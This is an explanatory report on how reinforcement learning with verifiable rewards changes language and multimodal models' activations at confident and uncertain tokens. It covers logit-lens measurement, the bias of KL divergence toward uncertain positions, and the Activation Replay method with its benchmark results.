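# How reinforcement learning changes a language model's activations at confident and uncertain tokens, and what that says about reasoning

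## Confident and uncertain tokens, the logit lens, and how a shift is measured

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, and many then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts math or programming problems and a program checks its answers. After RLVR, models solve more of these problems. The training also changes the network's internal vectors and output probabilities. Researchers have compared models before and after RLVR to find out whether these changes occur where the model was almost certain of the next token or where several continuations were plausible.

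Studies seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning changes a model's activations more at confident or uncertain tokens. *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (Xing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that among the internal states that carry an image, the confident ones shift most, whereas studies of generated text have found the largest changes at uncertain positions. These studies define confidence in different ways and measure it at different places in the network. The most common measure of change also gives larger values at uncertain positions even when the underlying change is the same size.

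### How RLVR trains a model

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models that have already learned to predict text. In RLVR, the model writes complete answers to a set of prompts, and a fixed function gives each answer a constant reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the rewarded ones more probable. Neither a person nor a second network judges the answers.

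*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Much later work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out compactly. For each problem the model samples a group of answers, and each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model samples eight answers to one problem, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and as *Self-Distilled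 Reasoner* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from the problem even though sampling the answers used compute.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a step that decided whether the solution would work counts as much as the comma after it. If RLVR moves confident and uncertain positions by different amounts, the difference must come from something other than the reward.

In this report, the base model is the checkpoint from which RLVR starts, and the RL-trained model is the result. Some experiments start from a model that has only learned to predict text, but in *Tulu 3*, RLVR came after training on human and machine preferences, so the base model could already follow instructions.

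### Activations and positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer holds at one place in the sequence is an activation, also called a hidden state. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, each activation is a list of 1,600 numbers and there are 48 layers. A layer adds its result to the vector it received and leaves the rest in place:

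h(l) = h(l−1) + f(h(l−1))

where h(l) is the activation after layer l and f is the layer's own computation. Part of that computation, attention, draws on the activations of earlier positions, never of later ones.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

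A language model predicts the next token at every position of the input, including the prompt, and not only at the end where a new token is due. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) stress this fact, which surprised their participants, in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that teaches newcomers about these internals. At a generated position, a token was drawn from the model's distribution and the answer continued from there. At an input position, the next token is already fixed, so the prediction goes unused, although later positions still draw on the activations there through attention.

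In a multimodal model, a separate encoder divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each. Image tokens are the input positions that hold these vectors, alongside the text tokens. An image token is usually followed by another image token, which isn't a word in the vocabulary. We can still compute a distribution over next words at such a position, but none of those words is the correct answer.

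### Entropy, for outputs and for layers

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a next-token distribution p,

H(p) = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

with the sum running over all tokens v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 at some position, and two others 0.02 and 0.01. Their terms in the entropy sum are 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, which add up to about 0.15 nats. At another position, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 1.28 nats. Exponentiating the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.2 for the first distribution and 3.6 for the second. A uniform distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have an entropy of 10.8 nats.

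"Confident" and "uncertain" here refer to low and high entropy in the model's distribution over the next token, not to whether the model is right. Entropy is also different from the probability of the token the model produced, though the two are related. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the median probability of the sampled token fell steadily as entropy rose. Other authors define "uncertain" differently. For example, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, counted a multiple-choice answer as uncertain when it was wrong, whatever its entropy.

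Even studies that use entropy can mean either of two quantities by it. Output entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution after the last layer. Layer entropy is the entropy of a distribution read off an intermediate layer, by the method described below. The two can differ a good deal at the same position. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tracked layer entropy in several model families as the models solved puzzles about family relations. The layers began to yield family words at around two-thirds of the depth, after which the entropy fell and then rose again in the final layers. A position could therefore count as confident if entropy is measured at the thirtieth layer, but less confident if it is measured at the output.

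*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), the best-known study of uncertain tokens in RLVR, measures output entropy at generated positions, while Xing and colleagues measure layer entropy at input positions. The terms "low-entropy tokens" and "low-entropy activations" therefore refer to different things, and a result about one does not contradict a result about the other.

The cut-offs differ too. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* ranks the tokens in a training batch by entropy and counts a chosen top fraction as high-entropy, so the share stays the same however sure the model is overall. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, split the tokens at the average entropy of a group of answers. Xing and colleagues count an activation as low-entropy if its entropy is below a fixed fraction of the highest in the same layer, so a single very uncertain patch can raise the cut-off for all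 the others.

### The logit lens and its trained variant

An activation is a list of numbers with no labels. The most common way to read one is the logit lens, which a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The model already has machinery that turns its last activation into a distribution over words. The logit lens applies the same machinery to an earlier activation:

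p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

where norm is the model's final normalisation. This amounts to deleting all the layers after l and looking at what would come out.

The logit lens could return noise, because a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily from one layer to the next and still compute the same output. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, which tends to keep successive layers in the same coordinates, and the usual penalty on large weights during training favours many small steps over a few big ones. GPT-2's readings start as nonsense or crude guesses in the early layers and come close to the final distribution well before the last layer. After "model with 175", where the passage continues "billion parameters", the top guess was "million" at an intermediate layer and a comma at the output.

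The logit lens does worse on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly released models, its top word in more than half the layers was often the input token. They also found a systematic bias in the probabilities it gives. Averaged over many positions, the logit lens gives some words more probability than the final layer does, and in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 or 5 bits. By the same measure, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, are 0.0068 bits apart.

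Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small learned correction before the reading:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l), together called the "translator". Researchers train the translator to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution, while keeping the model itself frozen. The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens and its readings predict text better, but which lens is better depends on the question. Curth and colleagues chose the plain logit lens because they wanted to know how close an activation already was to a readable answer, rather than what later layers would turn it into.

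If a base model and its RL-trained version each have their own translators, some of the difference between their readings may come from the translators. Belrose and colleagues found that translators trained on the base model LLaMA 13B still worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The error rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and did not rise significantly on conversations. This supports using one set of translators for both models, though Vicuna was not trained with RLVR. The plain logit lens has a similar problem, because training can alter W_U and the final normalisation. If researchers read each model through its own output matrix, they will count such a change as a shift in the activation.

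A reading from either lens shows that certain words can be recovered from an activation, but not whether later layers use them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore class both lenses as correlational in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Curth and colleagues found that answers recoverable from a model's intermediate layers can fail to reach its output. On the hardest of their puzzles, the correct answer could be read with the logit lens from intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to half the time, but accuracy fell to 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line to be filled in. They think an unfamiliar prompt format was partly responsible.

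To find out what a model uses, one has to change an activation and watch the result. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. At layer 20, the logit lens reading at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They then copy the activation into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, a method called activation patching, and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris", which shows that the activation can drive the answer. Most measurements of what RLVR shifts observe activations without changing them, as the logit lens does, and on their own they cannot show that a shift made the model reason better.

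### Ways to measure a shift

A shift is the difference between the base model and the RL-trained model at the same position of the same text. Both models are given the same text because, if each generated its own, the texts would soon diverge and there would be no matching positions to compare.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

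KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Researchers apply it to the models' outputs or, through the logit lens, to any layer. Its value depends on which model comes first. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.3 and shrinks all the others in proportion. With the base model first, the divergence is 0.35 nats. With the RL-trained model first, it is 1.46 nats, about four times as much, because the average then gives much more weight to the token that used to be rare. Xing and colleagues put the base model first. The penalty that many versions of GRPO use to keep the model near its starting point is a "reverse" KL, which puts the model under training first. Figures from the two directions are not comparable unless the shifts are small. KL values also don't add up like distances, as readers of *interpreting GPT* pointed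 out to its author, so summing them from layer to layer doesn't give the length of the total path.

A simpler measure is the change in the log-probability of one token, usually the one that appears in the text. Unlike KL, it shows whether the probability rose or fell. It is also close to the quantity PPO and GRPO use in training, which is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. However, it doesn't measure changes in the rest of the vocabulary. An even cruder measure is whether the most probable token has changed. This is easy to understand, and if the model always picks its top token, it shows exactly where the text would diverge. But a token's probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 while it remains the most probable, which is why Xing and colleagues consider KL more informative than this measure.

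Finally, one can compare activations directly, without converting them to vocabulary scores, by measuring the length of the difference between two vectors or the angle between them. This avoids the flaws of the logit lens, but it treats all directions alike, even though some affect the output more than others. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested how much this matters in ten open models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu sorted the directions of the final activation by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them, altered the activation along the weakest 5%, and compared the effect with random alterations of the same length. The logits moved less than under the random alterations, but in all ten models the predictions changed several times more, because those weak directions carry much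 of the difference between the leading candidates. Two activations can therefore be close together and still lead to different next words.

### Why KL runs higher at uncertain positions

Xu's result depends on a piece of algebra that also bears on the whole comparison of confident and uncertain positions. Let z be the base model's logits at some position, z + d the RL-trained model's, and p and q the two distributions. Write L(z) for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, the quantity by which softmax normalises. The log-probability of token v is then z(v) − L(z), and substituting this into the definition of KL gives an exact identity, which appears among the proofs in *DV-Lens* (2026):

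KL(p ‖ q) = L(z + d) − L(z) − Σ p(v) · d(v)

Now expand L(z + d) for small d. The first-order term is the average of d under p, and it cancels against the last term of the identity. What remains is second-order. The matrix of second derivatives of L is diag(p) − p·pᵀ, and, as *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) writes the result, KL is to this order half of dᵀ(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)d. Multiplied out, this is a variance:

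KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ · Var_p(d) = ½ · Σ p(v) · (d(v) − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average of d under p. In words, KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by the probability the base model gave it.

If one token holds nearly all the probability, d̄ is almost equal to that token's change. Its term in the sum is then close to zero, and the terms of all other tokens have weights close to zero. The variance is therefore small however the logits changed, provided they did not move far. Xu writes the same sum over pairs of tokens. Each pair contributes the squared change in the gap between their logits, multiplied by both their probabilities, and at a confident position at least one probability in every pair is small.

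An example with two tokens shows the size of the effect. In one case, the tokens start at an even split, with a gap of 0 between their logits. In the other, the gap is 5 and the first token has a probability of 99.3%. Lowering the first token's logit by 1 changes the logits by the same amount in both cases.

| Measure | From 50/50 | From 99.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the base distribution (nats) | 0.693 | 0.040 |
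| First token's probability, before and after | 50% → 26.9% | 99.3% → 98.2% |
| KL, base model first (nats) | 0.120 | 0.0047 |
| KL, RL-trained model first (nats) | 0.111 | 0.0066 |
| Change in the first token's log-probability | −0.620 | −0.011 |
| Change in the second token's log-probability | +0.380 | +0.989 |
| Second token takes the lead | yes | no |
| Distance between the two sets of logits | 1 | 1 |

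The uncertain position appears to have moved about 25 times as far as the confident one when measured by KL with the base model first. The variance formula gives 0.125 for the uncertain position, which is close to the exact value, and 0.0033 for the confident one, which is too low because lowering the gap also makes the distribution less confident along the way. Raising the gap from 5 to 6 instead gives a KL of only 0.0025 nats.

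Other measures are also biased. Counting changed top tokens favours uncertain positions, because the leading candidates there are already close together. The log-probability of the likelier token also changes more at uncertain positions, but that of the unlikely token rises more at confident ones. This second case is rare in a study that tracks the token in the text, because the text at a confident position nearly always contains the likely token. Only the distance between logits is equal at both positions, but it does not show whether the prediction changed in any way that matters.

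A plot of KL against entropy would therefore slope upward even if RLVR had moved the logits by similar amounts everywhere. The plot is still accurate about the output, which changes less at confident positions and determines which tokens the model will write. But the slope does not show that training changed the network more at uncertain positions. KL's tendency to rise with entropy also works against Xing and colleagues' finding about image tokens, which they measured by KL, so it cannot by itself have produced that finding.

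The approximation fails for large changes. If the first logit is lowered by 10 instead of 1, KL is 4.3 nats for the even split and 4.9 for the confident start. The two curves cross at a change of about 8.7. KL fully reflects a model's switch from near-certainty in one token to near-certainty in another. *DV-Lens* also proves that KL is never more than twice the largest change in any single logit, so a large KL always means a large change in the logits. At a confident position, however, KL can be small even when the logits have moved a good deal.

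Training itself also pushes less hard on confident positions, as He and colleagues show from the GRPO update. All tokens in an answer get the same reward, but when the model samples a token to which it gave probability π, the update pushes that token's logit in proportion to the advantage times (1 − π). A token at 99.3% gets a push of 0.007 times the advantage, and a token at 50% gets 0.5 times. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, the two-token example gives 0.013 at the confident position and 0.5 at the uncertain one, a factor of almost 40. All positions share the same weights, so updates computed elsewhere also move the logits at a confident position. The factor therefore describes the direct push, not the final shift.

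He and colleagues add a limit from information theory. Suppose we knew, partway through an answer, whether it would turn out correct, and updated the next-token distribution accordingly. On average, the KL divergence of the updated distribution from the original cannot exceed the original's entropy. The limit is 0.04 nats at the 99.3/0.7 position and 0.69 nats at the even split. This is only an upper bound on what a position could contribute, so a high-entropy position may still have no bearing on the outcome.

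Both arguments are about generated positions. GRPO's objective sums terms for the answer tokens and has none for the prompt tokens, so it never directly affects an image patch in this way, however confident or uncertain the reading there is. The patch's activations change only because the weights that process it also produce the answer.

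## Image tokens in multimodal models: which activations RL changes most

Xing and colleagues based their finding that confident image activations shift most on a comparison of three RL-trained multimodal models with their base models.

### The measurement

The input to these models begins with image tokens, followed by the words of the question. Xing and colleagues gave a base model and its RL-trained version the same image and question and compared their activations. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to each image token's activation in both models, which gave one distribution over the vocabulary per model. They ranked the activations in percentiles by the entropy of the base model's distribution and calculated KL(base ‖ RL-trained) for each.

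The ranking uses only the base model's entropy, so a patch that started out confident and became uncertain still counts as low-entropy. With the base model as the first argument, KL at a low-entropy patch is large mainly when training lowers the probability of the word the base model favoured. Suppose the base model gives one word a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03. If training brings both to 0.5, KL is 0.56 nats. If training instead raises the first word to 0.99, KL is only 0.01 nats. Large shifts at confident patches therefore suggest that RLVR weakened nearly certain readings rather than sharpening them further.

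Xing and colleagues begin with a diagram from the math benchmark MathVision, where the top two or three words at a patch differ between the base model and the reasoning model. They then compare three reasoning models on two types of data, and their heat maps show larger KL where the base model's entropy is lower, across the models and both types of data. They don't name these models or data types in the text. The experiments in the rest of the paper use MM-Eureka, VL-Rethinker and MMR1-Math, which solve math problems that come with images, DeepEyes, which zooms in on parts of high-resolution pictures, and Video-R1, which answers questions about video.

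### What the heat maps can show

Xing and colleagues normalised KL within each layer for illustration, so the colours show only relative size. For example, confident and uncertain patches might have average KLs of 0.4 and 0.2 nats in one layer, and 0.004 and 0.002 nats in another. Dividing by the largest value in each layer would make the two layers look identical, although the shifts in the second are a hundred times smaller. If each layer were instead scaled from its minimum to its maximum, even a trivial difference would fill the whole colour scale. The paper doesn't give the normalisation formula, and its text doesn't quantify the difference between confident and uncertain activations.

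Neither kind of normalisation changes the order of values within a layer, so the direction of the finding still holds. It is also the opposite of what KL's bias toward uncertain positions would produce. However, the plot doesn't show whether the shifts are large enough to affect an answer, or which layers shift most. Because low entropy is defined by percentile, the lowest tenth of patches counts as low-entropy even in a layer where every patch gives a very uncertain reading.

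Xing and colleagues at one point call the base models "instruct" models, meaning they had already been trained to follow instructions. The base scores they list for MM-Eureka-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B are identical, and match those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can already answer questions about images. The measurement therefore covers what further training adds to a capable assistant, and it may not carry over to RLVR on a model that has only learned to predict text. If a developer added supervised training between the instruct model and RLVR, the measured shift would include the effects of both. Models that share a base also provide less independent confirmation than models from different families would.

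### The perturbation study

A shift at confident image tokens could be harmless, or even help make the RL-trained model better. To test whether the shift is related to reasoning, Xing and colleagues sampled several correct and incorrect responses to a problem from MM-Eureka, then added random noise to the input. The noise changed the model's activations and, as a result, the KL divergence from the base model at low-entropy positions. For each noisy input, they measured the perplexity of the original responses.

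Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a given text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | input, earlier tokens) )

where T is the number of tokens in the response and y_t is the token at place t. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Because the response stays fixed while the input varies, a fall in perplexity means that the noisy input has made that response more likely.

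In the four cases shown in the main paper, the correct response had lower perplexity when the low-entropy activations were closer to those of the base model. In the supplement, Xing and colleagues report the opposite trend for incorrect responses, whose perplexity fell as the activations diverged further from the base model's. The problems cover statistics, metric length, algebra and combinatorial geometry. Xing and colleagues conjecture that this pattern might explain why moving the activations back toward the base model improves accuracy, but they leave the question for future work.

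Four cases are too few to establish a general relationship, and the paper doesn't explain how the four were chosen. A more serious flaw in the design is that noise can hide details in a diagram that the model needs to solve the problem. If stronger noise also pushes the activations further from the base model's, larger shifts will coincide with lower probabilities of the correct answer even if the shifts themselves do no harm. A wrong answer could become more likely for the same reason.

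The perturbation results don't include a comparison with high-entropy activations, which would help here. If the shift at uncertain patches followed perplexity just as closely, the noise would be the likelier explanation, and the confident patches would have no special role. Replacing activations directly is a better test because it doesn't degrade the image, and the results of that experiment do include the comparison.

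Perplexity is also an average over the whole response. A long solution contains many routine words, and small changes in their probabilities can move the average without affecting the step that determines whether the answer is correct. The perturbation study therefore doesn't show that the model would have changed its answer.

### What the logit lens reads at an image token

The measurement also depends on what layer entropy means at an image token. One common interpretation is that the logit lens gives the model's description of the image patch. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines it this way, as a distribution over words such as "cat" or "bottle" that describes the visual content. If this were right, low entropy would mean that the model had clearly recognised the patch.

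Some evidence supports this interpretation. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5, an open model that divides each image into 576 patches. They used 170 photographs that each contained a large object. In the best layer for each photograph, the top word correctly named the object at 23.7% of the patches that covered it. The best layer was late in the network, at 25.7 out of 33 on average. In Qwen2-VL-2B, an older and smaller model from the same family as the base model of MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker, the top word was correct at only 6.5% of the object's patches.

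These figures undercount the sensible readings because they include only those that name the object. On a patch of patterned sweater, for example, the logit lens gave "cross" and "diam", probably the beginning of "diamond". But some readings had little to do with the patch. Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches, possibly counts of the objects in the picture. When they replaced those patches with an average patch, the number words remained and the model's description of the picture didn't change. They suggest that such readings may be artefacts of the language model.

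*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested the logit lens on a larger scale, using 15 multimodal models. The researchers showed GPT-5 a marked region of an image and the lens's top five words, and asked whether any related to the region or to the image as a whole. GPT-5 judged at least one word to be related for 24% of image tokens, averaged over models and layers. The researchers' method, which compares an activation with the activations of words in a large collection of image captions, raised the figure to 68%. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 examples.

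Much of this gap comes from the early layers. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens gave a relevant word for fewer than 25% of image tokens at lower layers, though for models built on the language model OLMo the figure rose to 60–80% near the final layer. The tuned lens, which corrects some of the logit lens's errors on text, did not help. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the readings for a picture of a plate are also uninformative at first, and become "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. The caption method shows that early-layer activations do carry visual content, but the logit lens misses most of it. KL computed through the logit lens in those layers therefore compares readings that mostly don't describe the image.

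Krojer and colleagues observe that a higher score from the logit lens does not necessarily come with a more interpretable word. Sometimes the lens gives a plausible next word instead of one that describes the patch. In one image containing written text, it gave "potato" at a patch where the caption method gave "couch", as if completing the phrase "couch potato". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that in late layers (26 to 28), image patches often give high probability to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component of the activations that they attribute to a general bias toward text, the readings changed to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

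A patch could therefore have low layer entropy because the model has recognised a bench, or because its reading defaults to a comma. If RLVR mostly changed activations at the comma patches, the heat maps would look the same as if it had changed how the model recognises objects. Xing and colleagues don't break down their result by the kind of word at the low-entropy patches, so we can't tell from the plot which of these happened.

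The way these models are trained is another reason to be cautious about entropy at image positions. At text positions, training penalises a model for putting high probability on the wrong next word, which ties its entropy to how predictable the text is. Neo and colleagues point out that multimodal models of this kind don't learn to predict the next token at image positions. Without that penalty, low entropy need not mean that the model's confidence is justified.

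Layer entropy at an image token also can't reflect uncertainty about the question. *Encoded but Unused* explains that when the image comes first, its tokens can't attend to the question. Their activations depend only on the image, so a diagram of a triangle produces the same ones whether the question asks for an angle or an area. The shift that Xing and colleagues measured is therefore a change in how the model processes pictures in general, before it reads the question.

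Changing the right image tokens can still alter an answer. When Neo and colleagues replaced the patches covering an object and their immediate neighbours (about 33 patches on average) with an average patch, LLaVA 1.5 stopped naming the object in 72% of the cases where its description had originally included it. Replacing 40 random patches had this effect in only 2% of cases. These replacements were far cruder than a shift caused by RLVR, however. The effect of a shift also depends on the layer. A shift after the last layer cannot affect the answer, because no later position uses the image token's activation there.

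Xing and colleagues presented their work at CVPR 2026, a major computer-vision conference. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication. A useful replication would report KL in nats for each layer, list the words at the patches that changed most, and compare the activations directly, without the lens. It would also include a model given the same amount of further training without reinforcement learning, to show whether the pattern is specific to RLVR.

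### Confident text after attention leaves the image

Image tokens can influence an answer only if later positions attend to them. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) measured how much multimodal reasoning models attend to an image as they generate text. They tested GLM-4.6V-Flash and two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking on 300 problems each from MathVista (math with diagrams), HallusionBench (which includes deliberately altered images), and MMMU_Pro (expert-level science questions). Annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image needed for the answer.

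In each model, Raghu and Pandev selected the six neighbouring layers whose attention best matched the relevant parts of an image. They then measured the share of attention going to image tokens at seven points between the first reasoning token and the last answer token. This share fell by 65% to 91% across all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU_Pro, it fell from 9.9% to 0.9%. Attention to the boxes marking the relevant parts of the image fell by 57% to 91%.

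Some decline in attention to the image is expected, because the weights in each attention step sum to one and are shared between the image and a growing amount of text. The image may also become unnecessary once the model has written down the numbers in a diagram. Raghu and Pandev therefore checked whether answers were more often wrong when the model was confident but had given little attention to the image.

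They measure confidence by output entropy, calculated from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and averaged over the whole response. Incorrect responses had higher average entropy than correct ones in all nine combinations. They then took the fifth of responses with the lowest entropy and separated those that were also in the lowest fifth for attention to the image during the reasoning. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with the number of responses in brackets.

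| Model | MMMU_Pro, more attention | MMMU_Pro, little attention | MathVista, more attention | MathVista, little attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 5.8% (52) | 33.3% (6) | 7.7% (52) | 0% (8) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0% (29) | 40.0% (5) | 13.3% (45) | 0% (3) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% (43) | 20.0% (5) | 10.9% (55) | 0% (2) |

On MMMU_Pro, confident answers with little attention to the image were wrong more often, while on MathVista they were all correct. But the groups are tiny, and the three high error rates on MMMU_Pro come from five wrong answers out of 16. Raghu and Pandev rely more on a regression that uses all the responses and controls for their length. They found a significant penalty on MMMU_Pro for combining low entropy with low attention in GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, but on MathVista the effect was close to zero or slightly in the other direction. They think many MathVista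 problems can be finished symbolically once the model has extracted what it needs from the diagram, whereas other tasks require it to keep attending to the image.

This difference limits the use of attention as a warning sign. Raghu and Pandev tested a rule that rejected confident answers if attention to the image was low. Across 18 transfers from one benchmark to another, the rule reduced the error rate among accepted answers in six and increased it in 12.

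The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the decline, because Raghu and Pandev didn't test the models as they were before RL. They also measured attention without changing it, so they can't say whether keeping the model's attention on the image would have prevented the errors. Their results do suggest that, if attention in other layers declines in the same way, a shift at image tokens would act mainly early in the reasoning. It would affect later steps through the text the model had already written.

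## Restoring the base model's confident activations at test time

If the shift at confident image tokens harms reasoning, reversing it should raise the RL-trained model's scores. Xing and colleagues tried two ways to reverse it without changing any weights. They copied activations from the base model into the RL-trained model, and they adjusted the RL-trained model's input until its logit lens readings moved toward the base model's.

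### Swapping activations between two models

Activation patching usually copies an activation between two runs of the same model, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Xing and colleagues instead copied activations from the base model into the RL-trained model. Both models read the same image and question, and the base model's activations replaced the RL-trained model's at selected image tokens. The RL-trained model then wrote the answer. One version replaced only the low-entropy activations, and the other replaced only the rest.

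The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the benchmarks MathVerse (in its "vision only" form, where the question is printed inside the image), MathVision, and WeMath. The numbers in brackets are differences from the RL-trained model's scores.

| Model | Version | MathVerse | MathVision | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | Base model | 41.1 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| | RL-trained model | 45.1 | 30.6 | 36.8 |
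| | Low-entropy activations from base | 45.1 (0.0) | 31.6 (+1.0) | 36.6 (−0.2) |
| | High-entropy activations from base | 42.1 (−3.0) | 27.6 (−3.0) | 32.8 (−4.0) |
| VL-Rethinker | Base model | 41.1 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| | RL-trained model | 47.0 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| | Low-entropy activations from base | 47.5 (+0.5) | 33.5 (+3.2) | 35.3 (+0.5) |
| | High-entropy activations from base | 44.4 (−2.6) | 29.7 (−0.6) | 34.3 (−0.5) |

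Xing and colleagues report that MM-Eureka loses 4.0 points on MathVision, but a drop from 30.6 to 27.6 is 3.0 points. They also mention four models in the text, while their table covers two.

The low-entropy swap made little difference in five of the six cells, so most of the evidence that it helps comes from VL-Rethinker's 3.2-point gain on MathVision. The high-entropy swap lowered every score, erasing between 5% (VL-Rethinker on WeMath) and 75% (MM-Eureka on MathVerse) of the gain RLVR had added to the base model. The clearer result is therefore that the RL-trained model does worse with the base model's uncertain activations, while using the base model's confident ones does almost no harm.

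This result is strange because RLVR had moved the uncertain activations less, as measured by KL, so putting the old ones back should have had little effect. The logit lens may miss changes that later layers use. The number of activations replaced may also matter. Replacing nine-tenths of a model's image activations would probably do more damage than replacing a tenth, whatever their entropy, and Xing and colleagues don't report how many each swap replaced. They do say that the base model's activations don't align with the RL-trained model's representations, which is why they looked for a gentler method. If that mismatch lowers the scores, the losses don't show that uncertain activations have a special role. Replacing equal numbers of confident and uncertain activations would help settle this.

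### Activation Replay

The gentler method, Activation Replay, leaves the activations in place and changes the input that produces them. It has five steps.

1. The base model reads the image and question. At every layer l and image token i, the logit lens gives a distribution over words, with entropy e(l, i).
2. A mask selects the low-entropy activations. M(l, i) is 1 if e(l, i) < τ · max e(l), where max e(l) is the highest entropy in that layer and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Otherwise M(l, i) is 0.
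3. The RL-trained model reads the same input, with a vector x(i) added to each image token before the first layer. All these vectors start at zero.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to reduce the KL divergence between the two models' readings wherever the mask is 1:

 x(i) ← x(i) − α · ∇ [ KL(base ‖ RL-trained) · M ]

 where α is the step size, which Xing and colleagues call the strength.
5. The vectors are then fixed, and the RL-trained model writes its answer as usual.

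The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the RL-trained model's logits is q − p, where p is the base model's reading and q is the RL-trained model's. Suppose the base model gives two words probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 at some patch, and RLVR has changed both to 0.5. The derivatives are −0.47 and +0.47, so a descent step pushes the first word's logit up and the second's down. Where the readings agree, the derivative is zero. Backpropagation carries these derivatives back through the layers to the input vectors.

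The threshold τ sets how uncertain an activation can be and still count as low-entropy. If the highest entropy in a layer is 10 nats, τ = 0.2 selects activations below 2 nats, which is the entropy of about 7 equally likely words. With τ = 0.8, the limit is 8 nats, or nearly 3,000 equally likely words.

Image tokens can't attend to a question that follows them, so replay would learn the same vectors for an image regardless of the question. The exception is MathVerse's vision-only problems, where the question is part of the image.

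### Results on mathematics, visual search and video

Xing and colleagues tested replay on four RL-trained models and eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Each cell gives the score without replay, then with it.

| Benchmark | MMR1-Math-7B | MM-Eureka-7B | VL-Rethinker-7B | MM-Eureka-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (vision only) | 41.1 → 43.3 | 45.1 → 47.7 | 47.0 → 49.2 | 50.5 → 52.4 |
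| MathVision | 32.6 → 33.9 | 30.6 → 31.5 | 30.3 → 33.2 | 35.2 → 35.5 |
| MathVista | 71.0 → 71.9 | 73.0 → 73.5 | 72.0 → 72.4 | 72.1 → 74.0 |
| DynaMath | 53.8 → 54.2 | 51.8 → 52.4 | 54.7 → 54.9 | 62.1 → 61.8 |
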